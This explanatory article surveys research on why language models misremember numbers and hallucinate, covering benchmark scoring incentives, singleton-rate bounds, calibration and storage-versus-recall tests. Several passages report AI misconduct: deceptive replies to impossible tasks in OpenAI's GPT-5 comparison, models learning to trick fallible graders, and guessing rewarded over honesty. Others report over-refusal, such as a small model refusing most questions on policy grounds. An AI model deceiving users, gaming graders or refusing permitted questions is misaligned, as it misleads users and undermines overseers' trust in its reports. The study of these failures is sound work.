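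A small percentage error does not prove recall either. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the closing values of the S&P 500 for the previous two days, its average error for dates after its training data ended was 0.64%, nearly the same as its 0.61% from memory for earlier dates. Share indices usually move little in a day, so repeating the previous day's value is enough to get close. The difference shows in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days when it could have learned the answer, but on only 54% when it had only the recent values.

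The same problem makes it hard to test models as forecasters. When told to ignore everything after 2010, GPT-4o still judged correctly 98% of the time whether GDP growth in later quarters was above 2.5%, but its accuracy was 40% for the six quarters after its training data ended. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Federal Reserve paper, that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation looked as good as those from standard methods when it was prompted to forecast as if from a past date, but its forecasts of the real future were largely inaccurate. A model that recalls figures well may therefore still estimate poorly, and good results on past data can reflect recall rather than skill at estimating.

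GPT-4o gave little sign of when it was guessing rather than recalling. It supplied closing values for 292 of the 354 trading days after its training data ended. For earlier days, its stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The correlation between confidence and the size of its errors was only −0.14, where −1 would be ideal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did less well in the tests by Crane and colleagues. Its root mean square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation in the 2010s, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. The model followed the booms and recessions in GDP but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model that knows the general level will be close in any quarter, while GDP growth varies so much that the model has to remember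 the figure for the particular quarter.

Revisions added to the difficulty. Statisticians publish a first figure for GDP growth and revise it later, sometimes several times. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, Claude's replies resembled a blend weighted about 59% towards the revised figure and 41% towards the first. When they asked for the first figure, the weights were about 66% first and 34% revised. The training text contains both figures, often unlabelled. A blend may match neither figure, so an exact-match rule would mark it wrong, while a tolerance of half a percentage point might accept it.

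Crane and colleagues suggest that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found higher accuracy because of the model or the prompt. The two studies also marked GDP answers differently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compared replies with the first published figure. When Crane and colleagues did the same, the error they measured for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55 points.

### Are numbers the hardest facts?

In theory, numbers should be hard to recall because, as Moayeri and colleagues point out, many different strings of digits are plausible in a sentence, while the choice of words is narrower. This matters most when a model has not learned the fact. Someone guessing a politician's country of birth from the name will often be right, but someone guessing a four-digit number will almost always be wrong. GPT-4o's record on recent job figures suggests that numbers are no harder to learn than other facts when the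 training text repeats them.

A direct comparison suggests that quantities are not always the hardest facts for models to recall. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, without giving them documents to consult. There were 500 facts of each of four kinds. The table shows GPT-4o's results for English.

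| Kind of fact | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations between people or organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

Whether a fact is numerical explains very little of the variation in GPT-4o's error rate. If dates and quantities both count as numerical, GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% of numerical facts and about 22% of the others. It was wrong most often about dates, but only half as often about quantities as about relations, which are not numerical. With 500 questions of each kind, the gap between quantities and places could be due to chance, but the gap between dates and quantities is too large for that.

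Models may do badly on dates because the day, month and year must all be right, and because a person's life contains several dates. Shen and colleagues found that 28% of the wrong answers substituted one date for another, such as the date of death for the date of birth. Another 34% confused related people or things with similar names. These two kinds of mistake are more like each other than like a misjudged measurement.

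The comparison has limits. GPT-4o dates from 2024, two years before *FactNet*. The four kinds of question also concern different subjects, some more famous than others. A fairer test would ask for the mayor, county and population of the same towns, and check how often each fact occurs in the training text.

Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, asked language models more than 12,000 questions about local life, drawn from census data, local news and social media. On the structured questions, which include those based on census data, the models showed severe weaknesses in numerical reasoning and calibration. This does not establish that numbers are harder to recall than other facts, because reasoning with figures is a different task from recalling them, and the other questions were more open-ended.

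The gap between rich and poor countries also appears with facts other than numbers. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of more than 23,000 questions on notable events, found that models did better on countries with higher GDP and human development. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for whole lists of facts, models did worst on Africa and Asia. WorldBench's results for sub-Saharan Africa may therefore depend more on how much text covers those countries than on the difficulty of numbers.

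This evidence does not show that models generally recall numbers less well than names or places. Even within a single kind of number, recall varied greatly with the date, the fame of the subject and whether conflicting figures existed. A total of the regulations in force is more like a GDP figure than a mountain's height, because officials revise it and old totals stay in circulation. If the regulations cover an obscure trade, few texts will have repeated any total.

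## Why do models guess instead of saying that they do not know?

If hardly any text gives the number of rules on an obscure trade, the honest answer from memory is "I don't know", but a chatbot will often give a figure anyway. In one detailed account of why, three researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one at Georgia Tech argue that early training makes false guesses about rare facts almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers rely on then reward models for continuing to guess. The argument appears in the September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues that opens with the three wrong birthdays, and in a revised version for the journal Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

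### How true text can produce false answers

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Real collections contain falsehoods, and a model can learn those too. Kalai and colleagues ask whether it would still generate falsehoods if every sentence in the collection were true.

Pretraining teaches a model to assign probabilities that match the whole range of text people write, including sentences missing from the training documents. A program that always replied "I don't know", or that recited training documents at random, would never be wrong, but it would not meet this goal. A model can meet it only by generalising, and some facts follow no pattern from which to generalise. In a blog post, Kalai and colleagues compare this with pet photographs, from which software can learn to tell cats from dogs but cannot learn to tell a pet's birthday.

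The proof compares generating true statements with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true and the rest are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can double as a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability. If a question has E possible wrong answers, the sorter accepts an answer with a probability above 1/E and rejects the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

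Error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to the question, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. When both corrections are small, a model with a high sorting error rate must generate falsehoods at about twice that rate. The factor of 2 arises because only half of the statements in the pile are true.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the sorter accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is slightly too low, so the sorter rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about every true one, so its error rate is 50%. The valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", so V is 2, and δ is zero. The model must therefore generate a wrong date at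 least 2 × 50% − 2/364, or 99.5%, of the time. It actually does so 364/365, or 99.7%, of the time.

The inequality is useful because it holds for any model and any kind of fact, not just for guessed birthdays. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also produces false statements. A fact may be missing, or the model may be too crude for the task. For example, early language models that looked only at the previous two words could not tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so they were wrong at least half the time when both were equally common.

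The proof depends on δ being small. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers the sorter accepts and how often those answers occur in real text. If the model gave them too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues also assume that people ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. They call this assumption unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

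### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the singleton rate gives an estimate of the error rate. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of times that facts of that kind appear. Suppose a tiny collection has ten statements of birthdays, eight for Albert Einstein and one each for two local councillors. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

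The rate matters because it can be used to estimate how much a sample has missed, a result due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are singletons, about 20% of future questions about birthdays will probably be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model answers these questions about as often as such questions are answered in the training text, and its answers are almost always wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about 20% or more.

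A model can make these errors even if it remembers every singleton. Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, but still has an error rate of about 20% because it guesses the ones it has never seen. A real model that also forgot some of the singletons would have a higher error rate.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate. With N statements in the training text, and a probability of at least 99%:

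Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term with N allows for bad luck in sampling. This is what the bound amounts to for a singleton rate of 20%, if δ is zero:

| Birthday statements in the training text | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The popular summary, that models must be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, is therefore slightly too strong, but it is close for very large collections. The bound could not be much higher, because with 100 million statements the memorising model's error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

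The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, which is closer to true for birthdays than for counts of regulations. A model can infer that a small trade is unlikely to have 50,000 regulations of its own. But if several hundred counts are still plausible, nearly every guess will be wrong.

Facts such as country capitals are at the other extreme, appearing so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound then allows any error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between singletons, calibration and hallucinations. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Authors, libraries and other writers mention most publications several times, so the singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues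 suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Three birthdays and three dissertations

The theory applies to facts like Adam Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for it, which suggests that the model had not learned any one date and that its probabilities were spread over many. It guessed each time, although the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew.

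The models also got the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation wrong. He completed *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* and the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave another, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years are plausible for a computer scientist because the models had learned what dissertations in the field look like.

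These were released chatbots, so they had also gone through post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid common falsehoods. Developers could also teach it to say "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread over many answers, but Kalai and colleagues think that the way tests are scored discourages this.

### Why any guess beats silence

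Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Someone who guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and will still rank above someone who declined to answer all of them.

Taking off points for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is:

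p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. An answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average. The table shows how the penalty changes the value of that 70% answer.

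| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for an answer 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%. The Nature version has the correct figure, 3.

When a wrong answer loses one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A much smaller penalty is enough to discourage blind guesses at numbers. For example, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so a penalty of one hundredth of a point makes abstaining the better choice, provided that the model's probabilities reflect how little it knows.

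A test can have the same effect without negative marks if it gives one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and none for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain.

Such scoring was rare among the most influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from four well-known leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, scores replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

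### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's own results show how much accuracy can hide. The company tested two small reasoning models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA without web access. These are the figures from its blog post:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

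o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, lists the same shares of right and wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the Nature version, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The figures changed by several points, but the contrast between the models remained. OpenAI or its researchers ran all these tests, and the researchers have published the code for the rerun.

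The rerun also tested whether GPT-5-mini could recall fewer facts than o4-mini or only abstained more readily. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with about 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had evidently been declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, though more than half of the answers it chose to give were also wrong.

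### Telling the model the penalty

Many earlier tests also penalised errors, but without telling the models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. Students leave more questions blank when they know that wrong answers lose marks, and a model could adjust in the same way. They also want the main benchmarks to do this, because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

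In February 2026 they tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting each net score from the accuracy, so they may be off by a percentage point.

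| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would still have given all four models lower scores with the check. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, all four scored higher with it.

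Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped when the models did not use the check. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 out of 100, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, when the prompt explained that the scoring made guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. But the models did not adjust nearly enough for larger penalties. At penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A chatbot then has to judge from the question alone whether an error would matter.

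### Does the bound cover a chatbot that can abstain?

This work does not prove that chatbots will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their bound applies to models that have just finished pretraining, and to others that remain calibrated in the theorem's sense.

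The theorem allows for abstention. If a model's training text contains many people saying "I don't know", a calibrated model will give that answer about as often as they do, but it will not abstain every time it lacks the fact. Suppose the text always gives a date when someone asks about a birthday, and developers then train the model to reply "I don't know" every time. The model's error rate is zero, but δ is now 1, because the model gives all its probability to a reply that the text never contains. The inequality still holds, but it no longer requires any errors.

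In the theorem, "calibration" means that the model's outputs match the training text, so a good chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense. In the everyday sense, it means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which the theorem doesn't rule out. This may be easier for a model with little knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can decline to answer, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

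However, Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The list-and-calculator program never invents a figure because it abstains from any question that isn't on its list, which also makes it useless for those questions.

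### Do benchmarks really make models guess?

The scoring argument proves that guessing raises scores on most tests, but not that those scores cause the guessing. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that developers use scores to choose between data, methods and finished models, so they keep the choices that raise accuracy, including those that lead models to guess. That is plausible, but neither the study of ten benchmarks nor the experiment with the consistency check examined what companies did. The study looked only at how the benchmarks award points, and the experiment showed only what an accuracy ranking would reward.

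Some developers do release models that abstain rather than guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini and advertised its caution, although it scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also abstains on many hard questions. Developers can evidently give up some accuracy when they want to, and one large leaderboard now gives partial credit for abstaining.

Rewards during training offer a more direct explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives the model no credit for saying it does not know, the model learns to guess, whatever public benchmarks measure. OpenAI warns that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Kalai and colleagues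 note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

Customers may also encourage guessing. A chatbot that kept declining to answer would lose users to one that answered, unless users could tell which answers were false. Changing the benchmarks would do little about that. The argument about benchmarks is also convenient for an AI company because it places much of the responsibility on the people who write tests, although OpenAI writes some of the tests itself.

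### When the model has learned the fact and still gets it wrong

The singleton argument is about facts that a model never saw. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues examine errors that a model makes even though it has the information it needs. One of their examples is the question of whether a customer should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The customer needs to bring the car, but many models recommended walking, presumably because that is the usual advice in text about short distances.

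Hu and colleagues' main test used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both, then a fact that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose. In the version that offered only the two names, models from four companies, at various reasoning settings, got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. In many of the errors, the model failed to use facts that it had recalled correctly when asked about them separately.

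A second test had 500 everyday choices like the car wash one. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very common in the training text, which can override the one the question calls for. Their proof is weaker than their experiments because it assumes that once a question has named two candidates, the rest of the question does not change how the model weighs them. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue. They defend the assumption as a description of cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in training.

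These findings limit what penalties can achieve, though they are consistent with the general inequality, which covers any reason for confusing true and false answers. A penalty discourages a model from giving answers that it rates as unlikely. If the model assigns a high probability to a familiar but wrong association, it will give that answer at any reasonable penalty, as confidently as if it were true. Both tests forced the models to choose between two options, so they do not show how often the models would have abstained.

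### A guess or a hallucination?

Some people object to the word "hallucination" because a chatbot that makes up a birthday has not misperceived anything. Kalai and colleagues agree that the behaviour differs fundamentally from human perception, and repeatedly describe it as guessing or bluffing. Others prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory without meaning to deceive.

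"Guess" and "hallucination" refer to different sets of answers. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. By that definition, if DeepSeek had happened to pick the right autumn day, its answer would still have been a guess but not a hallucination. A model that repeats a common myth from its training text is hallucinating without guessing, because that answer appeared there many times.

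"Guess" is often the more useful word for someone reading a number. It suggests that the figure may change on the next attempt, that one lucky correct answer proves little, and that the remedy is to have the system report its confidence. But the word can also imply that the model knows it is guessing, as a person normally would. That should not be assumed, because experiments are needed to determine whether a model has any internal signal that separates guesses from recalled facts.

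### Can a model say how sure it is?

A model that can only answer or abstain can't show how uncertain it is. A chatbot could instead state a probability, as a weather forecaster does. Researchers measure how well these probabilities match the model's accuracy with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence, and half the answers in each group are correct. The gaps are 40 points and zero, so the error is 24 points.

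Models have often done badly by this measure. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of those tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. They answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, so they must have stated high confidence in many wrong answers. Their calibration errors would have been smaller on easier questions.

A model can be relatively good at deciding when to abstain and still be bad at estimating how likely its answers are to be right. In the Know2Guess tests by Meng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B had the best balance between answering and abstaining, but its stated confidence differed from the share of its answers that were right by an average of 48 percentage points. The gap was 44 points for Mistral-Small-3.2, which came second. Both are small models, so their figures should not be taken as typical of the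 leading ones.

Post-training can damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. Most users never see these internal probabilities, and a model can have well-calibrated ones and still write "I'm certain" about an answer to which it gives a low probability.

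A low calibration error does not guarantee truthful answers. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right, even though it would never have hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose testing what they call behavioural calibration. The tester states a confidence threshold in the question, varies it, and checks whether the model answers when it is likely enough to be right and abstains otherwise. This also avoids accurate but useless replies, such as a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

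### Training models to admit ignorance

Developers can turn any of these scoring rules into a reward for reinforcement learning. The simplest gives one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of L points for an error, with the same thresholds as before. Without a penalty, the model learns to guess at everything. If the penalty is so high that the model loses points on average, it can improve its score fastest by declining every question, and it may keep doing so without learning which ones it can answer. On SimpleQA, the four models of February 2026 would have lost points on average with a penalty of three points.

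Another approach is to reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani, Puri and colleagues train models to reason about their uncertainty. A standard tool for this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an average score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while stating 90% gives 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65. Stating the true probability gives the best average score, so a model cannot gain by overstating its confidence. The developer also has to reward correct answers, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

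OpenAI describes a narrower kind of training for GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, searching with a tool that returned only error messages, or describing a missing image. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The table compares GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
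|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies about impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% |

The fall is steep on the tests that resemble the training and modest on the others. GPT-5-thinking still answered almost half of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, and its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by only six percentage points. Training a model to say that an image is missing apparently does little to stop it from guessing at dates it cannot recall. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The results also do not show how many tasks GPT-5 wrongly declared impossible.

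GPT-5 improved far more on long answers. OpenAI reports that when asked to write biographies or detailed accounts of a subject from memory, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. OpenAI checked the claims using o3 itself with a search tool. A possible reason for the improvement is that a model writing a long answer can leave out a birth date it is unsure of without the reader noticing. If the question asks only for the date, the model can't leave it out or be vague without failing to answer.

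Reasoning before answering may help a model notice what it does not know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the o1 models, which think for longer, declined questions more often than the GPT-4o models. However, o4-mini also reasons before answering, and it declined only 1% of the questions in the same benchmark. Teaching a model more facts after pretraining can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which training on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

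Training of this kind can make a model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. For example, when the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA right and declined about a third of the questions. When told that abstaining would earn nothing, it got 46% right, so it had been withholding about nine correct answers per hundred questions. If it attempted everything it had earlier declined, roughly a quarter of those extra answers were right. Under a rule of answering only when at least 50% likely to be right, it was correct to decline most of those questions, but a user who could easily check the answers would have preferred to see them.

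A model can decline most unanswerable questions without declining many answerable ones. In the Know2Guess tests, Mistral-Small-3.2 declined 94% of the unanswerable questions and only 4% of the answerable ones, while Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models, failed in another way, by refusing about two-thirds of all questions on policy grounds, as if they were improper. Meng and colleagues gave it no credit for those refusals, because a reader can't tell from them whether the model knew the answer.

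## Is the right number missing from the model, and where does the wrong one come from?

When a model gives a wrong number from memory, it may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. An accuracy score does not distinguish between these errors, but they need different remedies. A missing fact requires more training text, a larger model or a search, while the model may be able to recall a stored fact if it reasons before answering.

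Researchers judge what a model has stored by what it can write when the conditions are as favourable as possible.

### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably use for training. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

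To test whether the model had stored the fact, the researchers gave it the beginning of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. This resembles training, in which the model learned to predict such text. Because chatbots also learn to answer questions, a second version of the test replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist.

To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different words. The other two reversed the question, naming Paterson and asking for the band.

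Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its markable answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as known only if it passed all four recall questions. Each model took the recall tests both answering directly and reasoning first. The table gives the results for five models as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but not known | Not stored |
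|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The rows fall slightly short of 100% because models sometimes worked out a fact that they had not stored.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored about 98% of the facts and GPT-5 about 95%, so most of their failures were failures of recall. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce even with reasoning, 87% were stored in the model. For GPT-5.2, the share was 72%.

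Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better. However, the results for the Gemma 3 family suggest that recall improved with size as well. The share of all facts that were stored but not known rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest model had stored five times as many facts. Among stored facts, the share that were not known fell from 91% to 41%.

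The gap between storage and recall also depends on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one question out of two, but as known only if it passes all four. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 83% of the facts it had stored, but all four questions for only about 65%. It would therefore have answered correctly on many of its "lost" facts if a user had asked in the original, easier direction.

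The storage test may also overestimate how much a model has stored, because about 100 words of an article can help the model guess what comes next. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but a model may still have narrowed down some of the remaining ones from the context.

The test also excluded facts that change over time, so it could not have included a count of the regulations in force. Facts in Wikipedia articles are more prominent than the number of rules on an obscure trade. For facts that training text mentions once or never, which the singleton rate describes, the more likely explanation is still that the model lacks the number.

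### Rare facts, reverse questions and reasoning

In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity hurt recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. The model had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, rarity also made a large difference to storage. Page visits are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text.

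Reverse questions were harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts when asked in reverse, compared with 83% in the original direction. The difference mostly disappeared when the models had four answers to choose from, and nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions in that format. This suggests that a model can store the link between two things and still have trouble producing one of them, though multiple choice also lets a model rule out bad options.

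If the same is true of numbers, a model might correctly say that the UK government's first list of retained EU law had 2,417 entries, but fail when asked what 2,417 refers to. A reader who uses the second question to check the first answer could then reject a correct figure.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. It can still change an individual answer, but on average neither wording was better at bringing out stored facts.

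Reasoning helped much more. Models specially trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall when answering directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from nine points to two.

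It is not obvious why reasoning helps with a question like where Oasis played their first show, which takes no calculation. The models with special training also became more consistent, so reasoning probably does more than vary the answers until a right one turns up by luck. A model might infer the answer from other facts, or it might write down related details, such as the band's origins in Manchester, that make the stored name of the club more probable. Calderon and colleagues favour the second explanation because the facts require only one step. Their results are consistent with it but do not rule out inference.

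Simply telling a model to reason step by step may not have the same effect. The Gemma 3 models had no special training in reasoning. When prompted to reason, they were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it nearly every time.

### When a familiar name leads to a guess

A model that cannot produce a fact can still decline to answer. Whether it does seems to depend partly on how familiar the subject is.

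In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept such as Texas or a first name. They traced how the features affected one another, then strengthened or suppressed some in the real model to see whether its answers changed.

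One group of features, active by default for any question in a chat, made Haiku more likely to say that it could not answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of such a person. It answered correctly about the basketball player Michael Jordan because features linked to familiar names and known answers suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers strengthened those features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

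This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Haiku declined to answer. The familiar name had apparently led it to answer without knowing a paper he wrote. A question about the number of rules on banking might produce a guess for the same reason, though the study did not test numbers.

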